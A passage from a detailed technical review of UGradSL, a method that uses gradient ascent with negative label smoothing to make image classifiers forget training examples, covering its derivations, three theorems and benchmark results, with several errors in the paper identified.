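# UGradSL: machine unlearning with gradient ascent and negative label smoothing

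## How UGradSL changes gradient ascent

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. It is needed when, for example, someone withdraws permission to use their photographs, or a developer finds improper or mislabelled examples after training. Deleting the files does not remove their influence on the model's parameters. UGradSL (short for "Unlearning using Gradient-based Smoothed Labels") is an unlearning method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs or newsgroup posts into a fixed list of classes. It uses an older method, gradient ascent, but changes the labels.

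Zonglin Di, Sijia Liu, Yang Liu and colleagues posted a preprint on the method in June 2024. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a much expanded version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The preprint reported results tuned first to match a model that never saw the deleted data, and then to produce as many errors as possible on that data without losing much accuracy elsewhere. The conference version keeps only the first goal and adds five rival methods to the comparison. Its abstract omits the preprint's headline figure, a 66% gain in unlearning accuracy over gradient ascent.

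### What an unlearned model has to match

An unlearning request divides the training data into a *forget set*, the examples whose influence must be removed, and a *retained set*, which holds everything else. The obvious way to remove that influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retained set alone. Researchers use this *retrained model* as the standard of comparison because the forget set cannot have influenced it.

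Retraining is also slow. With ResNet-18, a small image network, Di and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to retrain on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and about 26 hours on the much larger ImageNet. Deletion requests keep arriving, each one requires retraining again, and many models in use are far larger than ResNet-18. Approximate unlearning methods therefore start from the existing model and adjust it to resemble the one retraining would have produced.

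UGradSL builds on two of the simplest approximate methods, fine-tuning and gradient ascent. *Fine-tuning* here means further ordinary training on only the retained set, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades. Ordinary training uses gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes how the loss (a number for how wrong the predictions are) would change with each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient ascent* moves the parameters in the opposite direction, using forget-set examples, to raise the loss on them.

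Di and colleagues judge the outcome by these measures:

- *Unlearning accuracy*: the share of forget-set examples that the model now misclassifies.
- *Membership inference score*: the share of forget-set examples that an attack judges not to have been in the training data. The attack works from the model's responses.
- *Retained accuracy*: ordinary accuracy on the retained set.
- *Test accuracy*: ordinary accuracy on images outside the training data. When the forget set is a whole class, that class leaves the test set too.
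- *Average gap*: the mean absolute difference from the retrained model over the measures above, in percentage points. Lower is better.
- *Run time*, in minutes or hours.

A higher unlearning accuracy is not always better. When the forget set is a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained model misclassifies only 8.07% of it, because the remaining images are enough to learn the classes. A model that misclassified half of the forget set would have far overshot the retrained model's error rate. The retrained model's membership inference score is 17.41%, which means that the attack classifies more than four-fifths of the forget set as training data, although the model never saw those images. The score alone is therefore a poor measure of forgetting and should be compared with the retrained model's score.

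Fine-tuning shows how the average gap is calculated. On the same task, it reaches 1.10% unlearning accuracy (8.07% for the retrained model), a membership inference score of 4.06% (17.41%), 99.83% retained accuracy (100.00%) and 93.70% test accuracy (91.61%). The differences are 6.97, 13.35, 0.17 and 2.09 points, and their mean is 5.65. Nearly all of the gap comes from the two forget-set metrics, because ten more passes over the retained data barely made the model forget the other images.

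### One memorised image, worked by hand

Gradient ascent acts directly on the forget set, so it should do better, but the calculation for a single image shows its weakness.

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, the *logits*, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities q that sum to 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, compares each probability with a target t:

ℓ = −Σ tₖ log qₖ

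An ordinary label has target 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. As long as the targets sum to 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is qₖ − tₖ.

*Label smoothing* changes the targets. Ordinary label smoothing takes a little of the target away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* describes it as a popular way to reduce overfitting and improve test accuracy. Di and colleagues define both ordinary and negative label smoothing with one number, the *smoothing rate* α. Every class gets α/K, where K is the number of classes, and the true class gets a further 1 − α. Smoothing is ordinary when α is between 0 and 1. When α is below 0, it becomes *negative label smoothing*, which gives the true class a target above 1 and every other class a target slightly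 below 0.

With ten classes and α = −0.4, the target is 1.4 − 0.04 = 1.36 for the true class and −0.04 for each of the others. Suppose the model has memorised a photograph of a cat, so that it gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over the other nine classes.

| | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
| Plain target | 1 | 0 |
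| Gradient with the plain target | −0.001 | +0.0001 |
| Smoothed target | 1.36 | −0.04 |
| Gradient with the smoothed target | −0.361 | +0.0401 |

Ascent moves each logit in the direction of its gradient, so in both cases the score for "cat" falls and the other scores rise. With the plain label these changes are very small, and the smoothed label makes them 361 times as large. Di and colleagues name small gradients as one of the main reasons gradient ascent performs poorly, because after training the loss on well-memorised examples is close to zero, and so is its gradient.

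UGradSL's advantage over plain ascent is greatest at the start and shrinks as forgetting proceeds. When the probability of "cat" has dropped to 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 for plain ascent and −0.86 for UGradSL. At 0.1, the gradients are −0.9 and −1.26. Raising the learning rate of plain ascent would not do the same job. A rate 361 times as high would give it the same first step as UGradSL, but its gradient then grows several-hundredfold as the probability falls, and steps of that size would wreck the model.

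Smoothing also changes where the lost probability goes. Real classifiers rarely spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. Suppose the whole remaining 0.001 is on "dog". Plain ascent then raises only the dog logit, so the model first learns to mistake this cat for a dog. With the smoothed label, the gradient is 0.041 on the dog logit and 0.04 on each of the eight other logits, so ascent moves the prediction towards general uncertainty instead of one particular error.

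### Where the restored signal comes from

A short derivation explains these numbers. Write a = −α, so that a is positive under negative smoothing. The smoothed target is then (1 + a) times the ordinary label minus a times the uniform target, which is 1/K for every class. Cross-entropy is linear in its targets, so the loss splits in the same way:

ℓ(smoothed) = (1 + a) · ℓ(true label) − a · ℓ(uniform)

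Gradient ascent on the smoothed loss raises ℓ(true label) with weight 1 + a and lowers ℓ(uniform) with weight a. It therefore combines slightly strengthened gradient ascent on the true label with ordinary training towards a uniform prediction. Di and colleagues describe the second part when they observe that the smoothing term under ascent has the same gradient as ordinary positive smoothing under descent.

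For the cat photograph, the ascent part contributes 1.4 × (−0.001) = −0.0014 to the true class's logit, and the uniform part contributes −0.4 × (0.999 − 0.1) = −0.3596. Together they give the −0.361 in the table, with more than 99% coming from the uniform part. So at the start of unlearning, UGradSL's update on a memorised example mainly trains the model to be unsure, and gradient ascent contributes very little. The loss towards the uniform target is about 8.19 for this image, well above its minimum of log 10 ≈ 2.30.

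This brings the method close to *random labelling*, an older baseline that trains the model on forget-set examples with randomly chosen labels. If each label is a fresh draw from all K classes, the expected loss is exactly ℓ(uniform). The uniform part of UGradSL therefore has the same effect on average as random labelling with weight a, without the noise of the draws. This match depends on redrawing the labels during training, because a network can memorise wrong labels that stay fixed. If the draw leaves out the true class, the loss still splits into two parts, but the weights become 1.36 for ascent on the true label and 0.36 for training on random wrong labels. Other relabelling schemes are less similar to UGradSL. For example, boundary shrinking, which *CLUE* (2026) describes, gives each forget-set example the label of its nearest neighbouring class, and so trains the model towards one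 specific mistake.

Random labelling also avoids the vanishing signal. At full weight, its average push on the cat logit is 0.899, more than twice that of the smoothed label. UGradSL adds gradient ascent, which has little effect at the start but dominates later, because training towards a uniform prediction stops once the prediction is uniform, while ascent continues.

### The full loss and the algorithm

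Ascent alone would damage everything the model knows, so Di and colleagues combine it with ordinary training on retained examples. For a batch from each set, the loss is

L = p · Σ ℓ(retained examples) − (1 − p) · Σ ℓ(smoothed forget examples)

where p lies between 0 and 1. The paper's name for p is the "GA ratio", which is easy to misread: a larger p means *less* gradient ascent. In practice the authors choose p above 0.9. Setting p to 1 gives fine-tuning, and setting both p and α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent. With α = 0 and p in between, the result is a weighted form of gradient difference, an existing method that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on retained data. UGradSL thus changes gradient ascent in two ways at once, by adding retained examples and by smoothing the labels, and a comparison with plain ascent cannot separate the two effects.

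Even with a weight of p = 0.9, the retained examples give only weak protection at first. The smoothed cat photograph pushes its logit with a strength of 0.0361, while a retained image that the model has memorised equally well pushes back with 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, one-fortieth as much. The two pushes balance only after the probability of the retained image's true class has fallen to about 0.96, so the retained term mostly repairs damage and does little to prevent it. (This compares pushes on logits; how they combine in the shared parameters depends on the network.) The pushes can also cancel where they act on the same parameters. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) describes how the retained loss can make the model relearn what the forget loss has just removed, or the reverse.

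With a fixed smoothing rate the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from the trained model and choose p, α and a number of epochs, E.
2. Draw a batch from the retained set.
3. Draw a batch of the same size from the forget set, and replace its labels with smoothed ones.
4. Compute L on the two batches and take one ordinary descent step on it. The minus sign in L turns the step into ascent for the forget examples.
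5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the epoch ends, then begin the next epoch, until all epochs are over.

UGradSL and UGradSL+ differ only in when an epoch ends. UGradSL ends an epoch after one pass over the forget set, and UGradSL+ ends it after one pass over the retained set. Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 means forgetting 5,000 images and keeping 45,000. With batches of 64, an epoch takes about 78 steps in UGradSL and about 703 in UGradSL+. A UGradSL epoch visits only a ninth of the retained images, while a UGradSL+ epoch goes through the forget set nine times. Di and colleagues describe UGradSL as an extension of gradient ascent and UGradSL+ as an extension of fine-tuning, although both minimise the same L. On this task, UGradSL took 0.45 minutes, UGradSL+ took 3.07 and retraining took 24.66.

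### No floor under the forget term

Cross-entropy with an ordinary label cannot fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the model nears that lower bound. The forget term in L has no lower bound. As the probability of the true class approaches zero, the loss on that example grows without limit, and because the term carries a minus sign, L falls without limit. The uniform part resists once the prediction has gone past uniform, but only weakly. Near zero probability, it pushes the true class's logit up with a strength of 0.04, while the ascent part pushes it down with a strength of 1.4. This happens because the target for the true class is 1.36. No probability can reach that target, so the gradient on the logit is always at least 0.36 in size, which restores the signal on memorised examples but also prevents it from fading later.

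The retained term does not necessarily stop this either. Suppose the forget set is the entire cat class. The network can keep lowering the cat logit on every input for as long as training continues, just by changing that class's bias parameter. No retained image is a cat, so this does not raise the retained loss and may lower it slightly.

The outcome therefore depends on when training stops. The "convergence" that Di and colleagues describe, of UGradSL on the forget set and UGradSL+ on the retained set, amounts in the algorithm to finishing a pass over the data, since there is no minimum to converge to. Plain gradient ascent has the same problem. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), which applies label smoothing to language models, reports that ascent often forgets strongly but is severely unstable and can substantially harm a model's general usefulness. Di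 and colleagues' own runs also collapse if they continue for too many epochs. Users can't rely on the average gap to decide when to stop in practice, because computing it requires a retrained model, which would make unlearning unnecessary.

### The self-adaptive smoothing rate

The user also has to choose the smoothing rate. Di and colleagues offer a version that computes a separate rate for each forget-set example in each batch. They write that an example with many similar neighbours in the retained set needs less forgetting and should get a smaller rate, since a model trained without it would still have learned much the same thing from the neighbours.

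To find the neighbours, the program extracts the network's internal features for both batches and measures the cosine distance between every forget example and every retained one, scaled between 0 and 1. The rate for each forget example is the number of retained examples closer than a threshold β, divided by the batch size. By default, β is the median of all pairwise distances, so about half of all pairs count as close and the average rate is near 0.5 whatever the data.

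The quotient in this recipe lies between 0 and 1, but negative label smoothing needs a rate below 0. The quotient also rises with the number of neighbours, although the stated aim was a smaller rate for examples with many. The appendices do not resolve this, because they describe opposite effects. In Appendix D.1, a larger absolute rate means lower confidence on the example and therefore stronger forgetting. In Appendix D.2, examples close to many retained ones get a higher rate and "are updated more conservatively", while isolated examples get a rate near zero and are updated more aggressively.

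Suppose half the retained batch lies close to the memorised cat photograph, so that the rate is 0.5. With the plus sign printed in the algorithm, the true class has a target of 0.55 and a gradient of +0.449, so ascent makes the model *more* certain that the picture shows a cat. Reversing the sign gives a target of 1.45 and a gradient of −0.451, which produces strong forgetting. But crowded examples then get the hardest push and isolated ones get almost none, since a rate of 0 is plain gradient ascent, with a gradient of −0.001. Subtracting 1 from the quotient would give crowded examples a rate near 0 and isolated ones a rate near −1, as intended, but the printed algorithm doesn't include this step.

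Another doubt is that the printed code counts neighbors for the wrong examples. It builds a table of distances with one row per forget example and one column per retained example, then adds up each column. This gives the number of forget examples near each retained image, but the algorithm uses the number of retained images near each forget example. The two batches are the same size, so the result has the right length and the code runs without an error. If the experiments used this code, each forget example received a rate computed for an unrelated retained image. The average rate in the batch would still be correct, but the rates would not be adapted to individual examples.

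The adaptive version also takes about three times as long to run as the non-adaptive one, although the authors count about 4.4 million additional arithmetic operations per batch and call the overhead negligible. On CIFAR-10, the measured run time rises from 0.45 to 1.35 minutes for UGradSL and from 3.07 to 9.23 minutes for UGradSL+. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, run times somewhat more than triple. The count leaves out feature extraction, but one more forward pass through the network would not normally triple the time a training step takes.

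Di and colleagues link their paper to a public code repository, Label-Smoothing-Unlearn, and only the code that produced the results can show which sign and axis they used. The paper does not fully specify the procedure behind the adaptive-rate results, which it lists separately from the fixed-rate results.

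## What the theory shows about negative label smoothing

Di and colleagues support UGradSL with three theorems. Theorem 1 covers when gradient ascent reaches the retrained model, Theorem 2 covers when negative label smoothing brings it closer to that model, and Theorem 3 covers how well the result hides the labels of the forget set. The worked numbers and checks below are this report's own unless a source is named.

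### Theorem 1: gradient ascent and the retrained model

Let T(θ) be the total training loss of a model with parameters θ. It is the sum of R(θ), the loss on the retained set, and F(θ), the loss on the forget set. The theorem compares three models:

- θ₀, the original model, minimises T.
- θᵣ, the retrained model, minimises R.
- θₐ, which stands for the result of gradient ascent, minimises T + εF. The number ε is the weight on the forget set, and Di and colleagues set it to −1.

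The gradient of a loss is zero at its minimum, so the gradient of T − F is zero at θₐ. Di and colleagues approximate that gradient by a straight line starting from θ₀, where the gradient of T is zero. This gives the step from the original model to θₐ:

θₐ − θ₀ ≈ [∇²R(θ₀)]⁻¹ ∇F(θ₀), or Δₐ for short

Here ∇F is the gradient and ∇²R is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast the gradient changes in each direction. For the retrained model they expand the gradient of T around θᵣ instead. At θᵣ the gradient of R is zero, so only the forget set contributes:

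θᵣ − θ₀ ≈ [∇²T(θᵣ)]⁻¹ ∇F(θᵣ), or Δᵣ for short

Subtracting gives θᵣ − θₐ ≈ Δᵣ − Δₐ. Within these approximations, ascent reaches the retrained model exactly when the two steps are equal, which means

∇F(θᵣ) = ∇²T(θᵣ) [∇²R(θ₀)]⁻¹ ∇F(θ₀)

The theorem in the main text has a minus sign on the right-hand side, but the derivation in the appendix does not. The 2024 preprint by Di and colleagues had the minus sign in both places. A one-parameter example shows that the appendix is correct. Let R = 4.5θ² and F = 0.5(θ − 1)², so the retrained model is at 0 and the original is at 0.1. The forget gradient is −1 at the retrained model and −0.9 at the original, and the Hessians of R + F and R are 10 and 9. Without the minus sign, the right-hand side is (10/9) × (−0.9) = −1, which matches the forget gradient at the retrained model.

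The definition of θₐ causes a more serious problem. With a forget weight of −1, θₐ minimises T − F, which equals R. If R has a single minimiser, θₐ and θᵣ are therefore the same model, and the true gap between them is zero. The difference analysed in the theorem, Δᵣ − Δₐ, then consists entirely of errors in the two approximations. Di and colleagues bound these errors in an appendix, but the same bound then applies to the whole difference. According to the theorem, ascent can also end up farther from the retrained model than the original model was. This cannot happen under the paper's own definition if the minimiser is unique, and the proof includes no example of it.

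*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) formulates the objective more clearly as R − ρF, where ρ = 0 is retraining and only a positive ρ adds ascent. The paper shows that in linear regression a single Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, gives exactly the retrained model. Δₐ is such a step. In the one-parameter example, it changes the parameter by −0.9/9 = −0.1, from 0.1 to 0.

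### What practical ascent does instead

UGradSL never computes a Hessian, and plain gradient ascent leaves out the retained loss. In the example, plain ascent moves the parameter down from 0.1, passes the retrained model at 0 and keeps going. Di and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. The retrained model misclassified 8.07% of the forget set, while the model trained with ascent misclassified 3.44% after eight epochs, 10.34% after nine and 76.26% after ten.

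UGradSL does include the retained loss, but its objective is not the one in Theorem 1 either. Suppose a tenth of the data is to be forgotten and p = 0.9. Each forget image then appears nine times as often as each retained image, which cancels the nine-to-one weighting in the loss. Ignoring smoothing, the algorithm therefore descends on R − F. This corresponds to ρ = 1 in Zhao and colleagues' notation and a forget weight of −2 in Di and colleagues'. In the one-parameter example, R − F is smallest at −0.125, which is farther from the retrained model than the original was at 0.1.

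Early stopping would fix this example, since the path from 0.1 to −0.125 passes through 0, but it does not always help. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyses logistic regression with correlated forget and retained sets. For some sizes of forget set, the retrained model and the solution of combined descent and ascent lie on opposite sides of the original model, so every step moves the model away from the retrained one. The paper also compares 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. Most settings of plain ascent, and of ascent followed by descent on the retained set, either barely changed the model or broke it. The paper does not test smoothed labels.

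### Assumptions about the loss surface

The formulas for Δₐ and Δᵣ require invertible Hessians, which trained networks rarely have. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) found many zero or near-zero eigenvalues in the Hessian of a small image network, meaning that the loss is almost flat in many directions. They found the same pattern in the language model Llama-2, along with some negative eigenvalues. The usual fixes are to use a pseudo-inverse or add a small constant to the diagonal, but both can produce steps that are far too large. Di and colleagues argue that a converged model can be regarded as locally convex, and they plot the loss around a retrained CIFAR-10 model. The plot covers only two of millions of directions, so it can't rule out flat directions among the rest.

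There may also be no single retrained model to aim at. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that when a model has more parameters than it needs, many parameter settings fit the retained data perfectly. The original model may already be one of them, so minimising the loss on that data does not guarantee that it forgets anything. This applies here because the retrained CIFAR-10 model classifies its whole training set correctly.

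Theorems 1 and 2 measure only the distance between parameters, and even a small distance would not guarantee similar behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, unlearned models with similar weights or the same forget loss could still make very different predictions.

### Theorem 2: when smoothing reduces the gap

Theorem 2 starts from the approximate gap in Theorem 1 and asks whether smoothing can shrink it. Call that gap v = Δᵣ − Δₐ. Smoothing brings in a third update, Δₙ, which has the same form as Δₐ but uses the average gradient over the wrong labels. Let w = Δₙ − Δₐ. With K classes and smoothing rate α, the gap becomes

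v + c·w, where c = −α(K − 1)/K

A negative α makes c positive. The squared length of the new gap is

‖v‖² + 2c⟨v, w⟩ + c²‖w‖²

where ⟨v, w⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the two vectors point in broadly opposing directions. The last term is always positive unless w is zero, so smoothing helps only if the middle term is negative and outweighs it. This happens when

0 < c < −2⟨v, w⟩ / ‖w‖²

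or, in terms of the smoothing rate, when α lies between 2K⟨v, w⟩ / ((K − 1)‖w‖²) and 0. The best value is the midpoint of that range. (Smoothed Gradient Ascent, a 2025 method for language models, has its own formula for the best rate.)

The inner product must be strictly negative, but Di and colleagues also allow it to be zero. If v and w are perpendicular and w is not zero, any amount of smoothing lengthens the gap.

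If v = (1, 0) and w = (−2, 1), their inner product is −2 and ‖w‖² is 5, so smoothing helps for c between 0 and 0.8 and works best at 0.4. Adding 0.4w to v gives (0.2, 0.4), which reduces the distance from 1 to about 0.45. The distance cannot reach zero because w does not point exactly opposite v. At c = 1, the result is (−1, 1) and the distance grows to about 1.41. With ten classes, the best smoothing rate is α ≈ −0.44, and smoothing does harm below about −0.89.

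### The measured inner products

To check the condition, Di and colleagues plot the distribution of ⟨v, w⟩ in four settings. The preprint had only the first.

| Forgetting task | Network | Approximate span of the plot's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Selected people in CelebA, a set of face photographs | ResNet-18 | −300 to 0 |
| One class of ImageNet | ViT, a vision transformer | −7,000 to 0 |
| Random images from CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, an older image network | −6,000 to 0 |
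| One class of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | −5,000 to −1,000 |

Di and colleagues conclude that the condition always holds in practice, but they do not explain how they computed or approximated the inverse Hessians, or what a single count in the histograms represents. The axis is labeled "Gradient Inner Product". If they used plain gradients instead of the updates in the theorem, the inner product of the updates might have a different sign, because an inverse Hessian stretches some directions more than others. For example, (1, −2) and (1, 1) have an inner product of −1, but doubling the first coordinate of both vectors changes it to +2.

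The paper also omits the length of w, and the sign of the inner product alone is not enough to tell whether a particular smoothing rate helps. Suppose the inner product is −3,000 and there are ten classes. If w has length 100, rates between about −0.67 and 0 help, including the −0.4 that Di and colleagues often use. If w has length 1,000, only rates between about −0.007 and 0 help, and a rate of −0.4 would make the gap much larger.

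Even a complete set of measurements would not remove the problem inherited from Theorem 1, that v is an approximation error. The exact objective shows what smoothing really adds. Write a = −α, and let U be the forget-set loss with uniform targets. The smoothed forget loss is (1 + a)F − aU, as the loss identity in the previous section showed, so subtracting it from T leaves

R + a(U − F)

For cross-entropy, U − F is the sum, over the forget examples, of the true class's logit minus the average logit. Negative smoothing therefore adds a constant push on the true class's logit to the retraining objective. With α = 0 the minimiser is the retrained model, and a negative rate generally moves the minimiser away from it. Smoothing can still improve a practical run in which plain gradient ascent barely changes the model, because it strengthens the gradient on memorised examples, an effect Theorem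 2 does not analyse.

### Theorem 3: privacy for labels

Theorem 3 uses a form of *differential privacy*, a family of guarantees that limit how much an output can reveal about the data behind it. The version here protects labels. Let M be a procedure that takes an example's true label and produces a predicted one. M satisfies *ε-label local differential privacy* if, for any two true labels y and y′ and any predicted label,

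P(M(y) = prediction) / P(M(y′) = prediction) ≤ e^ε

This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the forget weight in Theorem 1. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, each prediction is equally likely whatever the true label was, so the prediction gives no information about that label.

Di and colleagues describe the unlearned model as minimising γ₁ times the full training loss minus γ₂ times the smoothed forget loss, where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive weights. For a single forget example, the total weight on its true label is then

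A = γ₁ − γ₂(1 − α(K − 1)/K)

and the weight on each wrong label is B = −αγ₂/K. If both are positive, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to these weights. The largest ratio between two probabilities is therefore A/B or B/A, and

ε = |log(A/B)| = |log((K/α)(1 − γ₁/γ₂) + 1 − K)|

With ten classes and γ₁/γ₂ = 1.5, the formula gives these results:

| α | ε | Probability of the true class | Probability of each other class |
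|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.71 | 82% | 2% |
| −0.4 | 1.25 | 28% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| −0.55 | 2.40 | 1% | 11% |

Making α more negative improves label privacy only until α = 1 − γ₁/γ₂, which is −0.5 here. Beyond that point, the true class becomes conspicuously unlikely, which also reveals it. Below about −0.556, A is no longer positive, so the theorem does not apply.

The guarantee also assumes that the model draws its predicted label at random from these probabilities. Most classifiers instead report the most likely class. At α = −0.4 that is still the true class, so anyone who sees the prediction learns the label even though ε is modest.

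Theorem 3 also does not cover the algorithm itself. The full training loss includes the forget examples, so the theorem's objective keeps training on them while also unlearning them. With γ₁ = 1.5γ₂, this amounts to ordinary training on the forget set with heavily softened labels. UGradSL's loss has no descent term for forget examples, which makes A negative, so the formula for ε does not apply. The condition also fails for the equal weights in Theorems 1 and 2, because A is negative for every negative α when γ₁ = γ₂.

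### Label privacy and retraining are different goals

Di and colleagues call ε = 0 the goal of machine unlearning. That requires uniform predictions on the forget set, so accuracy there would be no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Yet a CIFAR-10 model retrained without a random tenth of the images still classifies about 92% of the removed images correctly.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this holds in general for random forget sets. The retrained model was not trained on the removed images, so for that model they are like test images. The probability that its accuracy on n removed images differs from its test accuracy by at least δ is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For 5,000 images and a difference of three percentage points, this bound is about 1 in 4,000. If a method achieved perfect label privacy on a random forget set, its accuracy on that set would therefore differ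 from the retrained model's by about 80 points.

Label privacy also differs from membership privacy, which concerns whether an example was in the training data. A photograph's inclusion in a medical dataset may be more sensitive than its label. Di and colleagues' background section describes ordinary differential privacy as a guarantee that including or excluding one data point barely changes the model's output. Their theorem compares different labels for the same example, not models trained with and without it. Uniform predictions could even expose membership. If a model is confident about almost every ordinary photograph but completely unsure about a few, an observer has good reason to suspect that someone asked for those few to be removed.

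## Removing classes, groups and random examples from classifiers

Di and colleagues tested three kinds of deletion on image classifiers: removing a whole class, a random share of every class, and a group such as the photographs of certain people. The retrained models show how much forgetting each task requires.

| Forget set | Unlearning accuracy of the retrained model | Its membership inference score |
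|---|---|---|
| One class of ImageNet or CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| Random tenth of CIFAR-10 | 8.07% | 17.41% |
| Random tenth of CIFAR-100 | 29.47% | 53.50% |
| Random tenth of Tiny-ImageNet | 49.35% | 58.44% |
| 82 people in CelebA | 6.74% | 9.77% |
| One subclass of CIFAR-20 | 13.33% | 28.47% |

CIFAR-100 holds small photographs in 100 classes, CIFAR-20 is the same collection with 20 broader labels, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet. Most of the networks are ResNet-18. Besides gradient ascent, fine-tuning and random labelling, the main rivals are:

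- SalUn: Fan, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, apply random labelling only to the parameters with the largest forget-set gradients, by default half of the network.
- ℓ1-sparse: fine-tuning with a penalty that drives many parameters to zero.
- SCRUB: a student model learns to agree with the original model on the retained set and to disagree with it on the forget set.
- Influence unlearning: a formula estimates how the parameters would have differed without the forget set.
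- Boundary expanding: the forget examples move to an extra class of their own.
- PABI: fine-tuning with added noise, which gives a formal guarantee of forgetting.

### A whole class

A model cannot predict a class it has never seen, so the goal of class removal is complete forgetting. Several methods achieve this, so their ranking depends on their accuracy on other data.

| Method | ImageNet: average gap | Hours | CIFAR-100: average gap | Minutes |
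|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 26.18 | – | 26.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 23.25 | 2.87 | 43.12 | 1.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.43 | 0.01 | 10.36 | 0.06 |
| Random labelling | 4.05 | 1.17 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| SalUn | 3.87 | 1.95 | 1.02 | 2.15 |
| PABI | – | – | 0.83 | 20.09 |
| UGradSL | 2.23 | 0.01 | 11.93 | 0.07 |
| UGradSL+ | 2.32 | 4.19 | 0.64 | 3.37 |

On ImageNet, UGradSL matches the retrained model exactly on both forget-set measures. Its retained accuracy is 5.29 points higher (76.91% against 71.62%), and its test accuracy is 3.63 points lower (65.94% against 69.57%). The average gap across the four measures is 2.23 points, and more than half of it comes from UGradSL's gain in retained accuracy. That gain is hard to explain, because UGradSL ran for about half a minute, while nearly three hours of fine-tuning left retained accuracy at 70.66%.

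Higher accuracy raises the average gap even more in a test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The retrained transformer reached only 58.94% test accuracy, probably because it had not trained for long enough. UGradSL+ forgot the class almost completely and reached 77.26%, but its average gap is 12.85, nearly all of it because it was more accurate than the retrained model it was supposed to match.

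On CIFAR-100, UGradSL keeps test accuracy at 70.34%, close to the retrained model's 71.10%, but still recognises a third of the images in the forgotten class. Gradient ascent forgets 99% of the class but lowers test accuracy to 53.73%. Gradient ascent has a slightly smaller average gap, although many users would rather continue an incomplete deletion than repair a damaged model.

UGradSL+ has the smallest gap on CIFAR-100, but that ranking depends on a test accuracy that differs between versions of the paper. The conference version reports 72.12%. The 2024 preprint by Di and colleagues reports 74.12%, with every other measurement in the row the same, and its printed total for the row agrees with 74.12%. With that figure, the gap would be 1.14, larger than those of PABI and SalUn. On SVHN, UGradSL+ has a gap of 0.44, compared with 0.04 for SCRUB and 0.13 for random labelling.

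### A random tenth and larger shares

When the forget set is random, a method can forget too little or too much.

| Method | CIFAR-10: average gap | Minutes | CIFAR-100: average gap | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet: average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | 24.66 | – | 25.01 | – | 235.68 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.65 | 1.58 | 18.83 | 1.95 | 11.03 | 18.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.80 | 0.31 | 20.64 | 0.29 | 16.39 | 8.65 |
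| Random labelling | 2.24 | 1.98 | 7.41 | 1.20 | 4.04 | 27.08 |
| SalUn | 28.92 | 2.42 | 12.10 | 3.33 | 5.48 | 34.42 |
| UGradSL | 2.01 | 0.45 | 6.95 | 0.55 | 13.82 | 9.47 |
| UGradSL+ | 2.76 | 3.07 | 3.75 | 3.52 | 3.57 | 25.93 |

Fine-tuning and gradient ascent forget too little. On CIFAR-100, the models they produce misclassify less than 3% of the forget set, while the retrained model misclassifies 29.47%. UGradSL comes much closer to the retrained model on both CIFAR datasets, but on Tiny-ImageNet it loses 16.5 points of retained accuracy and does worse than fine-tuning.

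Random labelling is often close to one of the two versions, as their similar early updates would suggest. On Tiny-ImageNet, its gap is less than half a point larger than that of UGradSL+, but it may be the better choice in practice because its test accuracy is slightly higher than the retrained model's, while that of UGradSL+ is 7 points lower.

Di and colleagues also increased the forget set to half of the training data. The table gives average gaps.

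| Share forgotten | CIFAR-10: UGradSL | UGradSL+ | SalUn | CIFAR-100: UGradSL | UGradSL+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.01 | 2.76 | 28.92 | 6.95 | 3.75 | 12.10 |
| 20% | 2.37 | 2.04 | 1.11 | 5.92 | 7.71 | 6.32 |
| 30% | 1.66 | 1.25 | 1.76 | 4.71 | 5.28 | 6.31 |
| 40% | 2.27 | 2.42 | 2.78 | 4.72 | 6.29 | 4.81 |
| 50% | 2.87 | 1.91 | 2.65 | 4.98 | 5.91 | 5.00 |

The paper states that its method "always outperforms the other baselines" in these tests, but SalUn has a clearly smaller gap when 20% of CIFAR-10 is forgotten. Many of the other differences are too small to support a ranking. When half the data is forgotten, the forget set and the retained set are the same size, so epochs have the same length and UGradSL and UGradSL+ become the same algorithm. Their gaps still differ by about one point on each dataset, and this difference must come from different settings or from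 chance.

The CIFAR-100 results also contain a likely copying error. UGradSL's means on all four measures are identical to two decimal places at 20% and 30%, although the standard deviations differ. Its gap from the retrained model changes only because the retrained model's results change.

### Why SalUn appears to fail at 10%

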